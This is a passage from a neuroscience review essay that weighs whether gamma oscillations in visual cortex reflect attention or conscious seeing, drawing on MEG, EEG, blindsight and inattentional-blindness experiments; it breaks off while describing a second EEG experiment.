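# Do Gamma Oscillations Track Attention Rather Than Visual Awareness?

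## What gamma, attention and awareness are, and the argument that connects them

Gamma oscillations are fast rhythmic fluctuations in the brain's electrical activity, at roughly 30 to 100 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz). They appear in many brain areas and many species, and much of the research on them concerns the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Around 1990, some neuroscientists proposed that gamma rhythms distinguish conscious seeing from the large amount of visual processing that happens without awareness. Later work tied much of the same activity to attention, the favouring of some stimuli over others. The two ideas are hard to test separately because people mostly see what they attend to.

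According to Buzsáki and Wang's *Mechanisms of Gamma Oscillations* (2012), Jasper and Andrews first used the term "gamma waves" in 1938, for small fluctuations at 35–45 Hz, and Das and Gastaut introduced the term "cognitive rhythm" in 1955. Buzsáki and Wang define gamma as 30–90 Hz, but other researchers extend it to 120 or 150 Hz (Ichim, Barzan and colleagues, *The gamma rhythm as a guardian of brain health*, 2024), so a "gamma" result is hard to interpret without knowing which frequency range was used.

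### The rhythm and how researchers record it

Neurons signal each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes from excitatory neurons (in the cortex, mostly pyramidal cells) make the receiving neurons more likely to fire, and spikes from inhibitory neurons make them less likely to fire. Gamma can arise from a loop between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. A group of pyramidal cells fires and excites the inhibitory neurons around it. About 5 milliseconds later, those neurons fire and stop the pyramidal cells from firing. When the inhibition wears off, the pyramidal cells are still receiving input, so they fire again. At gamma frequencies of 30 to 100 Hz, each cycle takes 10 to 33 milliseconds.

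Models with inhibitory neurons alone also produce the rhythm, provided that the neurons inhibit each other and get enough input to fire. Ichim and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the two mechanisms coexist or compete in a living brain. Inhibitory neurons are essential in both, and Buzsáki and Wang describe an experiment on mice by Cardin and colleagues (2009) that supports this. Light could trigger a fast-firing class of inhibitory neurons in some of the mice and pyramidal cells in others. Forty flashes a second produced a gamma rhythm when they drove the inhibitory neurons but not when they drove the pyramidal cells. Eight flashes a second produced a slower rhythm, but only when they drove the pyramidal cells.

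Gamma rhythms appear in the summed activity of many neurons, even though single neurons typically fire irregularly, so the recording method matters. A fine electrode inside the cortex picks up the spikes of nearby neurons and also the local field potential, the combined voltage of the surrounding tissue. Most such recordings come from animals. In people, surgeons sometimes lay electrodes on the surface of the brain, usually to find the source of epileptic seizures, and researchers can use the same electrodes for electrocorticography (ECoG). Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic field just outside the head. EEG and MEG need no surgery, so they are the usual tools for studying gamma in healthy volunteers, but their signals are blurred.

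The blur weakens some signals more than others. When many neurons fluctuate in step, their fields add up and reach distant sensors. When they fluctuate out of step, the fields largely cancel. *A non-invasive, quantitative study of broadband spectral responses in human visual cortex* uses this to explain why rhythmic gamma carries well to sensors outside the skull, while the broadband rise in power that accompanies unsynchronised activity is much fainter there. A strong response at an electrode in the cortex can therefore be barely detectable at the scalp. *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?* also acknowledges that EEG and MEG usually cannot reveal which cellular mechanism produces a gamma signal.

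### Four measurements under one name

Papers use "gamma" for at least four things, and the categories overlap.

Narrowband gamma is a true rhythm. It appears as a bump, typically 10 to 20 Hz wide, in a power spectrum, which plots how strongly a signal fluctuates at each frequency. Broadband high gamma is a rise in power over a wide range, often 70 to 150 Hz, with no bump. It need not be a rhythm. Each spike comes with a sharp change in the local field, and a sharp change contains many frequencies, so more spikes mean more power across the whole range.

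Ray and Maunsell (2011), in *Different Origins of Gamma Rhythm and High-Gamma Activity in Macaque Visual Cortex*, separated the gamma rhythm from high-gamma activity by varying the size of a stimulus. They showed two monkeys striped patches, or gratings, of six sizes, up to a radius of 2.4 degrees of visual angle, while the animals attended to something elsewhere on the screen. In the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision), larger gratings strengthened the rhythm near 50 Hz but reduced both the neurons' firing rate and the power at higher frequencies. A researcher could therefore report that gamma rises or falls with stimulus size, depending on which frequencies they measured.

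Choosing the right frequency limits does not fully solve the problem. One of the monkeys had a second true rhythm near 90 Hz, well inside what many papers call high gamma, and power from spikes extended down to about 50 Hz when the rhythm was weak. A single measure of power from 30 to 100 Hz can therefore mix a rhythm with the amount of spiking. Ray and Maunsell note that attention tends to change gamma power and firing rates together. If attention raises broadband gamma, that may only show that neurons fire more for attended stimuli, which would be true whether or not the brain uses rhythms.

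Gamma also depends on the image being viewed. *An image-computable model for the stimulus selectivity of gamma oscillations* reports recordings from three people with electrodes on the brain surface, who looked at 86 grey images. High-contrast gratings produced large narrowband gamma, while noise patterns and curvy textures produced little or none. Most of the images did produce large broadband responses. Many gamma experiments use gratings, so their results may not apply to faces or photographs.

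The gamma bump may contain more than one rhythm. Murty, Shirhatti and colleagues (2018), in *Large Visual Stimuli Induce Two Distinct Gamma Oscillations in Primate Visual Cortex*, found a slow rhythm (25–45 Hz) alongside the usual fast one (45–70 Hz), both in monkey V1 and in the scalp EEG of 15 people. Raju and Ray (2026), in *Differential burst dynamics of slow and fast gamma rhythms*, measured the two in monkeys at about 20–35 and 40–65 Hz. Both rhythms come in short bursts, but the slow bursts last longer and the slow rhythm is more synchronized across distant sites. A rhythm can also be present without a visible bump, because bursts scattered over time and frequency can produce a flat spectrum. Ichim and colleagues showed this with artificial signals, so we can't tell from their work how often it misleads people in practice.

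Induced gamma is gamma that follows a stimulus without keeping a fixed phase from one trial to the next. The wave may be at its peak 200 milliseconds after the picture appears on one trial, and at its trough on the next. Averaging the raw signals would cancel the peaks against the troughs, so researchers usually compute the power on each trial and average that. The result can look like continuous activity lasting hundreds of milliseconds even when single trials contain only a few brief bursts. In scalp recordings, tiny involuntary eye movements also produce an electrical spike with frequencies in the gamma range, although the spike is neither an oscillation nor a signal from the cortex. If people make these movements more often in one condition than in another, the two conditions will differ in apparent gamma too.

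Synchrony between sites is a property of two signals and not of one. The common measure is coherence. For a given frequency, one writes the amplitude and phase of the two signals on each trial as complex numbers X and Y, and computes

C = |⟨XY\*⟩|² / (⟨|X|²⟩ ⟨|Y|²⟩)

where the angle brackets stand for the average over trials and Y\* is the complex conjugate of Y, so that the product XY\* carries the difference between the two phases. If the phase difference and the ratio of the amplitudes are the same on every trial, coherence is 1. If the phase difference varies at random, the products cancel and coherence falls towards 0. Gamma power can double at both sites with no change in coherence, so a rise in power is not evidence that two areas are coordinating. Coherence has its own weakness at the scalp, where a single source can reach two sensors and make them look synchronised.

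### How experimenters set attention and measure awareness

Nobody has a fully satisfying definition of attention or consciousness, but there are working ones. *On the Neural Mechanisms Subserving Consciousness and Attention* (Tallon-Baudry, 2012) uses definitions in which the experimenter manipulates attention by telling people beforehand which aspect of a stimulus matters (its place, colour or direction of motion), and measures consciousness by asking whether they saw or heard something. Selective attention means favouring some stimuli over others in processing, by place, feature or object. Visual awareness is consciously seeing a stimulus, and the evidence for it is normally the person's own report.

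In a typical experiment, a cue at the centre of the screen points left or right, and a faint grating then appears on the cued side or the other side. The experimenter sets the contrast so that people see the grating on some trials and miss it on others. The same physical stimulus can therefore be attended and seen, attended and missed, unattended and seen, or unattended and missed. By comparing these conditions, researchers can in principle separate the effects of attention from those of awareness.

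However, the experimenter randomly assigns where participants should attend but doesn't control whether they see the stimulus. Differences between seen and missed trials are therefore correlational, and lapses of attention on trials where participants were supposed to attend could produce them.

Task relevance is related to attention and easily confused with it. A stimulus is task-relevant if a person needs it to carry out the instructions. Suppose someone watches the middle of a screen, where letters and faces alternate, and presses a key whenever an X appears. The faces are in plain view and in the place the person is attending to, but they are irrelevant to the task. Relevance can therefore vary while spatial attention stays the same, so gamma that follows relevance does not necessarily follow spatial attention.

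Reports are an imperfect measure of awareness. To say "I saw it", a person has to hold the percept in memory, decide that it was clear enough to count and prepare a response. Researchers call these steps post-perceptual processes because they depend on a conscious percept but are not needed to have one. Brain activity that differs between seen and missed trials may reflect these steps rather than the seeing itself. A missing report is also ambiguous. In inattentional blindness, people who are busy with a demanding task fail to report something clearly visible, such as an extra shape on the screen. They may never have seen it, or they may have seen it and forgotten it at once.

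### How gamma became a candidate for consciousness

In the late 1980s, researchers recording from the visual cortex of cats found that neurons some distance apart could fire in synchrony at gamma frequencies. Two groups of neurons about 7 millimetres apart oscillated together, at around 50 Hz, when a single bar moved across the part of the visual field that both covered. The correlation was weaker when two shorter, separate bars moved there instead. Synchrony seemed to indicate that the two groups were responding to one object.

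Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, turned this into a proposal about awareness. They started from the binding problem. Different areas of the visual cortex respond to an object's motion, colour and shape, so something has to unite those responses into the perception of one object. They proposed that attention first selects a location in the scene. Feedback from the selecting system then synchronises the neurons that respond to the object there, probably at 40–70 Hz, and this binds the object's features. The synchronised firing also activates working memory, which holds a few items for a few seconds, and the person is aware of what enters it. They also allowed for a fleeting form of awareness that doesn't need this kind of binding, but thought it would be hard to study.

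In *Binding and Consciousness*, Revonsuo and Newman (1999) credit Crick and Koch as the first to connect binding explicitly with a theory of consciousness. Crick and Koch acknowledged that the evidence was thin at the time. They called the idea that oscillations activate working memory attractive but without experimental support. They also noted that most of the cats studied had been lightly anaesthetised, so their state of awareness was unknown, although similar oscillations had been found in alert cats.

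Crick and Koch proposed that attention causes gamma synchrony, which leads to awareness. A finding that attention increases gamma therefore fits their theory and the rival view, that gamma is related only to attention, equally well. The two views make different predictions only about stimuli that people attend to without seeing, or see without attending to.

Thirteen years later, in *A framework for consciousness*, Crick and Koch (2003) withdrew part of the claim. They no longer thought synchronised firing was sufficient for the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC), the minimum neural activity that is jointly sufficient for a given conscious experience. They pictured competing groups of neurons, which they called coalitions, with the contents of the winning coalition reaching consciousness. They thought synchrony probably helped a coalition while it was forming, but might never occur if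 there was no competition, for instance with a single bar in an empty field. A coalition that had already won might also continue without synchrony.

Strictly, they gave up only the claim that synchrony is enough for awareness. But the revised account implies that synchrony may not be necessary either, since a person can see a single bar in an empty field. The example is odd, because a single moving bar had synchronised the cats' neurons very well. The revision also moved gamma closer to attention, because in the 2003 framework attention biases the competition between coalitions.

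### The argument

From here there is a short route to the conclusion that gamma was never about consciousness:

1. When experimenters vary attention and awareness separately, gamma follows attention.
2. What gamma does for attention is route signals, that is, control which of several available signals influences a receiving area.
3. Routing can be done without a rhythm.
4. So gamma has no special link to consciousness.

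Step 1 is a claim about experiments, and it depends heavily on which gamma band they measured. The best-known complication is an MEG experiment, reviewed by Tallon-Baudry, in which one gamma band tracked attention and a lower-frequency one tracked awareness.

Step 2 infers a function from a correlation. It relies on communication through coherence, Pascal Fries's hypothesis that two groups of neurons communicate effectively when their rhythms line up. The hypothesis concerns synchrony between groups, but many of the experiments behind step 1 measured gamma power from outside the head, so the two steps may not be about the same gamma activity. Step 2 also fails if synchrony is a by-product of signals that would pass between the groups anyway.

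The support for step 3 comes from engineering. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, contain an operation called attention, which computes how relevant each input is and mixes the inputs accordingly, without any oscillation. This shows that routing can work without oscillations, but leaves open how brains do it.

Step 4 denies a "special link" between gamma and awareness. This means that gamma is not part of the NCC, and that when gamma and awareness occur together, it is because attention makes people more likely to see things. Steps 1 to 3 do not strictly entail this conclusion. Someone could accept all three and still reject it if they think that routing signals between areas is part of what it takes for a brain to be aware of anything, and that brains happen to use gamma for routing.

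## Experiments that vary attention and awareness separately

People see more of what they attend to, so comparing seen with missed stimuli picks up effects of attention as well as awareness. Suppose a faint grating appears equally often in the attended and unattended locations, and people see it on 60% of attended trials and 40% of unattended ones. Attended trials make up 60% of the seen trials and 40% of the missed ones. If attention raises gamma by an amount g and seeing adds nothing, average gamma will be 0.2g higher on seen trials. Sorting the trials by report alone would make that difference look like a correlate of awareness.

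Some tasks make it hard to notice when attention and awareness are being confused. In the attentional blink, people watch a rapid stream of items and often fail to report a second target that comes shortly after the first. Tallon-Baudry points out that some researchers have used this task to look for neural correlates of consciousness, while others have used it to measure the limits of attention over time. Any brain activity common to these studies could reflect either awareness or attention.

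The two-by-two design gets around this by comparing like with like. Write G for average gamma, with A or U for attended or unattended, and S or M for seen or missed. Since the image is the same in all four conditions, three quantities describe the result:

awareness effect = ½[(G_AS − G_AM) + (G_US − G_UM)]

attention effect = ½[(G_AS − G_US) + (G_AM − G_UM)]

interaction = (G_AS − G_AM) − (G_US − G_UM)

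In the example above, the calculation correctly gives an awareness effect of zero and an attention effect of g. The interaction measures whether seeing the stimulus changes gamma more when people are attending. The calculation needs trials in all four conditions, but some researchers doubt that one of them, in which the stimulus is seen but truly unattended, ever occurs.

### Whether attention and awareness come apart

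The best-known case of attention without awareness comes from blindsight, in which people with damage to V1 respond correctly to things in the blind part of their visual field while denying that they see them. Robert Kentridge and colleagues found that GY, a patient with blindsight, responded faster to a target in his blind field when a cue had directed him to the right place, even though he did not perceive the target. In 2008 they reported a similar result in people with normal vision. Coloured discs made invisible by a mask still affected how fast people judged the mask's colour, and the size of the effect depended on where people were attending.

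GY may be an unusual patient. *Neural Correlates of Visuospatial Attention to Unseen Stimuli in Hemianopic Patients* describes a group of people blind in half of the visual field. Attention changed their brain responses to unseen stimuli but not their behaviour. The researchers suspect that these patients differed from GY because their lesions were more extensive. Brain recordings from healthy people are easier to generalise from. About 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, the EEG shows a wave on the side of the brain opposite the location to which attention has moved. According to Tallon-Baudry, this wave also appears when a mask prevents people from reporting the target.

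Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya argued in 2007 that people can also be aware of things without attending to them. One of their examples was that people who are busy with a hard letter task in the centre of the screen can still tell whether a photograph flashed off to the side contains an animal. Jeroen van Boxtel presented a different kind of evidence at the Vision Sciences Society's workshop *Dissociations between top-down attention and visual awareness*. He and his colleagues varied attention and awareness separately and measured how long an afterimage lasted. Attending to the original pattern shortened the afterimage, and seeing the pattern lengthened it. These opposite effects would be strange if attention and awareness were one process.

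In 2012, Michael Cohen, Patrick Cavanagh and colleagues argued instead that attention is necessary for awareness. They accepted that it is not sufficient, because it can act on things people do not see. They said the letter task had left people with some attention to spare. When Cohen and others gave people harder tasks, such as following several moving discs at once, many failed to notice even a photograph of a natural scene.

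In practice, "unattended" means "less attended", because no experimenter can show that a visible stimulus received no attention at all. This makes Cohen and colleagues' view that awareness requires attention hard to refute, since they can argue that any stimulus people see received a little attention. The evidence for their view is also incomplete, because some apparent inattentional blindness may be rapid forgetting.

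Brain recordings haven't settled whether attention and awareness have separate mechanisms. In *Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting*, Liu, Bayle and colleagues recorded from 727 contacts inside the brains of 13 people with epilepsy as they tried to detect barely visible targets after attentional cues. In a statement from the Paris Brain Institute, *Links between attention and conscious perception highlighted*, Jianghao Liu said the data show the opposite of the hypothesis that the two functions are perfectly isolated and use different networks. But the two functions could interact and still have partly separate mechanisms. Davidson and colleagues (2020) thought behavioural evidence for a separation was accumulating, but that it was still unclear whether the neural mechanisms are distinct.

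The gamma experiments require only that attention and awareness can vary somewhat independently, which both camps accept. The dispute matters again when researchers find gamma that tracks awareness of "unattended" stimuli and conclude that attention played no part.

### Three models and their predictions

Tallon-Baudry distinguishes three ways attention and awareness could be connected. In the gateway model, a stimulus can reach awareness only if the person attends to it voluntarily or it is salient enough to attract attention. In the reverse-dependence model, which attentional processes are engaged depends on whether the person is aware of the stimulus. In the cumulative influence model, attention and awareness start out independent and combine only when the person decides what to report.

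She added the decision stage because reporting awareness requires choosing between "seen" and "not seen". In standard models of such choices, evidence builds up in a decision variable until it reaches a criterion. Attention and awareness could both add to that variable without affecting each other.

In their simplest form, the models predict these patterns of brain activity:

| Model and signal | Attended, seen | Attended, missed | Unattended, seen | Unattended, missed |
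|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway: awareness signal | high | low | low | low |
| Reverse dependence: attention signal | high | low | low | low |
| Cumulative influence: awareness signal | high | low | high | low |
| Cumulative influence: attention signal | high | high | low | low |

The first two rows are identical, so a signal that appears only for stimuli that are both attended and seen fits either model. Choosing between them would require other evidence, such as the order in which signals appear. The cumulative influence model is easier to recognise because it predicts two signals, one that responds only to attention and one that responds only to awareness.

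### Two gamma bands in one experiment

Wyart and Tallon-Baudry (2008), in *Neural Dissociation between Visual Awareness and Spatial Attention*, found that pattern in the gamma range. They used the typical cueing task, with gratings so faint that people reported seeing them only about half the time. They recorded MEG throughout and analysed stimulus-induced activity from 30 to 150 Hz.

Gratings that people saw produced more mid-frequency gamma than gratings they missed, over the visual cortex on the side of the brain opposite to the stimulus. The increase was there whether or not people were attending to that location. Attention, for its part, changed gamma at higher frequencies, and it did so for seen and missed gratings alike. (Tallon-Baudry's later review calls the lower of the two bands "low-frequency" gamma, but it is the same result.)

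The experiment only partly supports the claim that gamma follows attention, because high-frequency gamma followed attention but mid-frequency gamma followed awareness. Anyone arguing against a link between gamma and consciousness has to explain away the second finding. Christof Koch, Marcello Massimini and colleagues reported both findings in their 2016 review of the search for neural correlates of consciousness. They wrote that high-range gamma goes with attention regardless of whether people see the stimulus, while mid-range gamma goes with visibility. Quoting only the first part of that summary would make a mixed result look like support for step 1.

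The two bands were separate in the brain but not entirely separate in their influence on behaviour. People saw attended gratings slightly more often than unattended ones. When Wyart and Tallon-Baudry looked at single trials, mid-frequency activity drove the decision between "seen" and "unseen", but high-frequency activity had a small influence too. One way to write this is

D = b + w₁M + w₂H

where D is the decision variable, b a starting bias, M the mid-frequency activity and H the high-frequency activity. The person reports "seen" when D exceeds some criterion. The single-trial result then amounts to a large w₁ and a small but positive w₂, which fits the cumulative influence model well.

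Tallon-Baudry's further claim that the double dissociation is compatible only with that model seems too strong. In the gateway model, a stimulus can also reach awareness by attracting attention to itself, and a grating that appears on an otherwise empty side of the screen might well do so. A cue changes how much attention each side gets, but doesn't reduce it to zero on the uncued side. The result does rule out a gateway model in which seeing-related gamma increases with the attention that the cue controls. Cohen and colleagues could still say that a minimum of attention was present whenever people saw the grating.

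A follow-up analysis traced the awareness-related response to the lateral occipital cortex, a visual area on the outer side of the back of the brain, and complicated its interpretation. In *How ongoing fluctuations in human visual cortex predict perceptual awareness*, Wyart and Tallon-Baudry (2009) tested whether drifting attention could explain why people see a faint stimulus on one trial and miss it on the next. Gamma in that area before the grating appeared predicted whether people would report seeing it, but did not reflect attention.

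That counts against the idea that all awareness-related gamma really reflects attention. But activity that precedes a stimulus can't be the experience of it. Tallon-Baudry interprets it as a decision bias, meaning that the visual cortex can be biased towards "something is there" before anything has appeared, regardless of how strongly it then responds. In the equation above, this gamma would belong to b. If gamma in the lateral occipital cortex can make people readier to say "seen", then a link between gamma and reports of seeing, even in a visual area, doesn't establish that gamma is linked to seeing itself.

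### Gamma near 40 Hz without awareness

Schurger and colleagues (2008), in *Distinct and independent correlates of attention and awareness in a hemianopic patient*, used MEG to measure GY's gamma activity while he judged the orientation of targets in his blind field after an attentional cue. They set the contrast at his threshold for reporting awareness, which for him meant a feeling "that something happened" rather than ordinary sight. His judgements were better than chance and about equally accurate whether or not he reported that feeling.

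When healthy people miss a faint grating, they usually also know less about it, so a difference in gamma between seen and missed trials might reflect how much information they took in rather than awareness. GY's results address this problem because accuracy stayed about the same while reported awareness changed.

Schurger and colleagues found a significant effect near 40 Hz that did not depend on awareness. They link the effect of the cue to an involuntary shift of attention towards the target, and conclude that attention is captured in a similar way with or without awareness. They also conclude that a stimulus-induced change of power in the traditional gamma band is not sufficient for sensory awareness.

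This finding constrains the early theories, because 40 Hz lies at the edge of the range that Crick and Koch singled out in 1990. The constraint is limited, though, because an insufficient condition can still be necessary. The finding also concerns power, whereas Crick and Koch's proposal was about synchrony, which can't be inferred from power alone.

The experiment also produced evidence linking gamma to awareness. *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?*, a review by Sedley and Cunningham, reports that narrowband gamma was stronger when GY perceived the stimuli than when he did not perceive identical ones. They caution that, because his other cortical responses were not reported, the stronger gamma could have been part of a larger overall response. So GY, like the healthy volunteers, seems to have had one gamma effect that went with awareness and another that didn't.

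The two experiments found awareness-independent effects at different gamma frequencies, though. These effects were at the higher frequencies in the healthy volunteers, but near 40 Hz in GY. The kind of attention may explain part of the difference, because the volunteers followed a cue deliberately while GY's attention moved involuntarily. GY's damaged visual cortex may also contribute. Whatever the explanation, a frequency from one of these experiments can't serve as a general marker of attention or of awareness.

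Some philosophers and psychologists think that people with blindsight, like GY, have faint, degraded conscious vision that they are reluctant to call seeing. If so, GY may have had a little awareness when the 40 Hz effect occurred. This is less likely because he was asked to report any feeling that something had happened, which is an easy standard to meet, but it can't be ruled out.

### Earlier responses, and a different kind of signal

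The gamma effects reported in 2008 came more than 200 milliseconds after the grating appeared, so attention could have acted at an earlier stage. The gratings were too faint to evoke a measurable early response, so they could not reveal that stage. In *Early dissociation between neural signatures of endogenous spatial attention and perceptual awareness*, Wyart, Dehaene and Tallon-Baudry (2012) therefore used stronger gratings and made them hard to see with a mask. An arrow pointed left or right. After 600 milliseconds a grating appeared for 17 milliseconds, and 50 milliseconds after its onset the mask, a high-contrast ring, appeared around the same place. The arrow indicated the correct side for 65% of the gratings. Participants first judged the grating's orientation, guessing if necessary, and then said whether there had been a grating.

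The analysis included 12 of the 16 participants, because the other four could not stop their eyes from moving towards the mask. Attention strengthened the response over the back of the head at 90–110 milliseconds by the same amount for detected and missed gratings, so this early effect did not determine what people detected. The first difference between detected and missed gratings came later, at 110–130 milliseconds, mostly over the temporal cortex at the side of the head, and it appeared for both cued and uncued gratings.

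These were not gamma responses. They came from averaging the MEG signals in step with the stimulus and filtering out everything above 40 Hz, and the separate analysis of rhythms stopped at 30 Hz. The experiment therefore supports a separation between attention and awareness, but it can't confirm that the separation falls between two gamma bands, so it isn't a replication of the 2008 result.

Participants in this experiment detected 49.0% of the cued gratings and 49.5% of the uncued ones, so attention gave them no measurable advantage. Wyart and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the mask always showed people where the grating had been. This unusual result limits what we can conclude from the experiment. If attention had no effect on detection, its early effect could hardly have determined whether people saw the gratings. Attention might well decide what people see in a crowded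 scene, where objects compete, and the researchers leave that possibility open.

Participants also judged orientation no better than chance, even for gratings they reported detecting (51.0% correct). GY, by contrast, could judge orientation without feeling that anything had happened. "Awareness" in these experiments therefore covers different experiences, from sensing that something flashed before a mask to seeing a faint grating.

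A later response, from about 220 milliseconds, spread over both temporal lobes and the frontal cortex. It was the same for missed gratings as for trials with no grating, whereas the early response had differed between the two. Around the same time, attention shifted towards masks on the uncued side, and the shift was faster and stronger if the person had detected the grating there. This looks like reverse dependence, with awareness drawing attention. The cumulative influence model may therefore describe the first 200 milliseconds of this task reasonably well but omit an interaction that follows soon after.

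### Whether the two-band result holds up

No direct replication of the split between two gamma bands seems to have appeared by 2026, which is a long time for a result that so much of the argument depends on. Tallon-Baudry cites four studies from 2006 to 2009 in which different mental processes, active at the same time, went with different narrow gamma bands. These are not four independent confirmations, because they include the 2008 experiment and the one on GY, and Tallon-Baudry co-authored both.

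Other experiments provide partial support. Liu, Paradis and colleagues (2012), in *Activity in the lateral occipital cortex between 200 and 300 ms*, tested 14 people with faint coloured gratings and found a difference at roughly the place and time that earlier gamma work would suggest. *Cortical networks involved in visual awareness independent of visual attention* (2016) describes a task in which people noticed the stimulus in only one of two conditions, although it attracted about as much attention in both. This isolates awareness well, but the researchers used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and is far too slow to register a gamma cycle. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociable Electroencephalograph Correlates of Visual Awareness and Feature-Based Attention*, varied both attention and awareness in 16 people, but measured averaged EEG responses rather than gamma.

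The wider research on awareness hasn't converged on gamma either. *The spectral dynamics of visual awareness* (Tafuro, 2023) describes the findings on awareness and brain rhythms as mixed. *New evidence and challenges in ERP and MEG correlates of consciousness* (Filimonov, Koivisto and Revonsuo) concludes that the most reliable correlates from twenty years of research are two components of the averaged EEG response. Averaging removes induced gamma, so those components aren't evidence for or against a role for gamma.

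Sample size is a particular problem here because the conclusion depends on not finding certain effects. The claim that attention doesn't affect mid-frequency gamma rests on finding no attention effect in that band, but gamma is weak in MEG, so a modest effect could easily go undetected. In the masking experiment, sensitivity to the grating was 1.40 at the cued location and 1.21 at the uncued one, where 0 means no ability to detect it. That difference was not statistically significant with 12 people, but this doesn't show that attention had no effect. Each person was shown 224 uncued gratings and missed about half of them, so the conditions that matter most for testing independence had the fewest trials.

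Searching from 30 to 150 Hz, across many sensors and several hundred milliseconds, gives many opportunities to find a difference by chance. In addition, if attention has a significant effect in one band but not in another, that doesn't show that the two bands differ significantly. A convincing replication would fix both bands in advance and test directly whether attention affects the higher band more than the lower one, and whether awareness affects the lower band more.

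The type of gamma behind the mid-frequency effect is also uncertain. Sedley and Cunningham classify it as narrowband, but they note that the overall gamma response was fairly broad and that only the difference between perceived and unperceived gratings was confined to a narrow range. A narrow difference between two broad responses doesn't show that there was a rhythm with its own peak. They also write that narrowband visual gamma needs large patterns with strong contrast, and these gratings were so faint that people missed half of them. The high-frequency effect may also reflect extra spiking rather than a rhythm.

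Faint stimuli add a complication, because the visual system's response to them varies by chance from trial to trial, and people will tend to say "seen" when the response happens to be strong. Any activity that carries evidence about the grating will then be higher on seen trials, whether or not it has anything to do with experience. This is because selecting trials on which the decision variable D passed the criterion also selects for high values of everything that feeds into D. High-frequency gamma should therefore be slightly higher on seen trials, even if it reflects attention alone. A study of faces, *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence*, distinguished the two and concluded that gamma follows the evidence in the picture, not whether people are aware of the face.

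Participants' reports are also a noisy measure of awareness. In the masking experiment, participants reported a grating on 10.9% of the trials without one. If they guessed at the same rate whenever they failed to detect a real grating, about one in eight of their correct "present" reports was a guess. In the study of faces, some participants were less willing to report a face in the MEG session than in the first session. The researchers acknowledge that their results concern the threshold for responding, which may differ from the threshold for awareness.

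In the masking experiment, Wyart and colleagues made participants wait before answering and varied the positions of the words "present" and "absent", so nobody could prepare a particular finger movement while the grating was still being processed. This removes the motor response from the comparison, but not the decision or the need to remember what one saw. Pitts and colleagues (2014) argued that researchers comparing aware with unaware trials may often have mistaken such post-perceptual processes for conscious perception. The mid-frequency gamma effect of 2008 is open to that objection, because people had to report every grating and the effect began late enough for them to be holding the grating in memory already. Varying where people attend doesn't answer the objection, because gratings in the unattended place were just as relevant to the task.

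## Gamma when a stimulus is seen but irrelevant to the task

To separate gamma linked to seeing from gamma linked to remembering and deciding, researchers need stimuli that people see but that are irrelevant to their task. *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness* (Pitts, Padwal and colleagues, 2014) reports three EEG experiments with such stimuli.

Pitts and his co-authors tested two candidates for the neural correlate of consciousness, induced gamma and the P3. The P3 is a positive voltage over the top and back of the head that appears in the averaged EEG from about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. Both had been cited by supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that a stimulus becomes conscious when activity suddenly spreads through large brain networks that make it available for memory, speech and action. Pitts's team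 reasoned that a true correlate of consciousness should appear whenever people see the stimulus, whether or not they need it for the task.

### Squares that people missed, noticed and then needed

Experiment 1 reused EEG recordings that the group had analysed for a different purpose in 2012. The 32 people in the analysis watched a grid of 400 short white lines, surrounded by a ring of eight red discs. About once a second, the lines changed orientation for 300 milliseconds. Half of these changes produced a random arrangement, 40% produced a square and 10% a diamond.

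The display stayed the same throughout, but the instructions changed. At first, people looked for an occasional dim disc in the ring, and nobody told them about the shapes. They then filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers classified 16 of the 32 as inattentionally blind to the squares. The questions also alerted people to the shapes, so when they went back to looking for dim discs, all 32 noticed the squares. In the last phase, they ignored the discs and looked for diamonds, so they needed to tell squares from diamonds. They still didn't press a key for a square, so preparing a finger movement can't explain the brain's response to it.

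Pitts and colleagues measured gamma at 30–40 Hz, 360 to 440 milliseconds after each change, at ten electrodes over the back of the head. Within each phase they subtracted the response to random arrangements from the response to squares. The phases had to come in a fixed order, since people can't go back to not knowing about the squares, and the subtraction keeps tiredness or adaptation from being mistaken for an effect of the instructions. These are the differences in microvolts:

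| Phase | People who missed the squares at first | People who noticed them unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Disc task, before the questionnaire | −0.019 | −0.005 |
| Disc task, after the questionnaire | 0.023 | −0.017 |
| Diamond task | 0.290 | 0.194 |

Only the two differences in the diamond task were statistically significant. Gamma did not measurably change when people became aware of the squares, but it rose when they needed the squares for the task. The P3 also differed significantly only in the diamond task, where it was 3 to 4 microvolts larger for squares than for random arrangements.

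The gamma was induced, because Pitts and colleagues found that the consistency of its phase from trial to trial followed a different pattern from the gamma itself over time, across the scalp and between conditions. They also ruled out eye-movement artefacts, because the gamma was confined to a few electrodes at the back of the head, was absent from the channels beside the eyes, and was later and narrower in frequency than such artefacts.

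The same recordings contain some evidence that people in the middle phase saw the squares more than occasionally. An earlier response in the averaged EEG, often called the visual awareness negativity, appeared whenever people were aware of the squares, whether or not the squares mattered to the task. This response is a negative voltage over the back of the head at about 200–300 milliseconds. It was also larger in people who said they had seen the squares more often, which was not true of gamma or the P3. The recordings may still have missed a weak gamma response to seeing, because slow averaged responses are much easier to pick up at the scalp than gamma.

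The choice of what to measure is a more serious limitation. Pitts and colleagues chose the time window, frequencies and electrodes from the average over all conditions. Since only the squares in the diamond task produced a clear response, that response largely determined these choices. They could have missed awareness-related gamma at another time or frequency, and their analysis didn't go above 85 Hz.

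They also point out that attention and awareness changed together in this experiment. Someone who starts noticing squares is probably paying them some attention, so the visual awareness negativity may be a correlate of attention. This is less of a problem for the gamma result, because gamma stayed flat when both changed. Gamma did rise during the diamond task, but people had to move their attention from the ring to the grid to do that task, so the rise might be an effect of spatial attention. The discs may also have competed with the squares while people were attending to the ring.

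### Keeping attention on the same part of the screen

The second experiment had no ring. A third of the changes in the grid produced a rectangle, a third produced three or four small patches of red lines, and the rest were random. The patches appeared where the edges of a rectangle would have been. People spent half of the session looking for rectangles of a particular orientation and the other half looking for a particular number of patches. Half of the people did the rectangle task first. Both tasks required attention to the same part of the screen, and people did about equally well on them.

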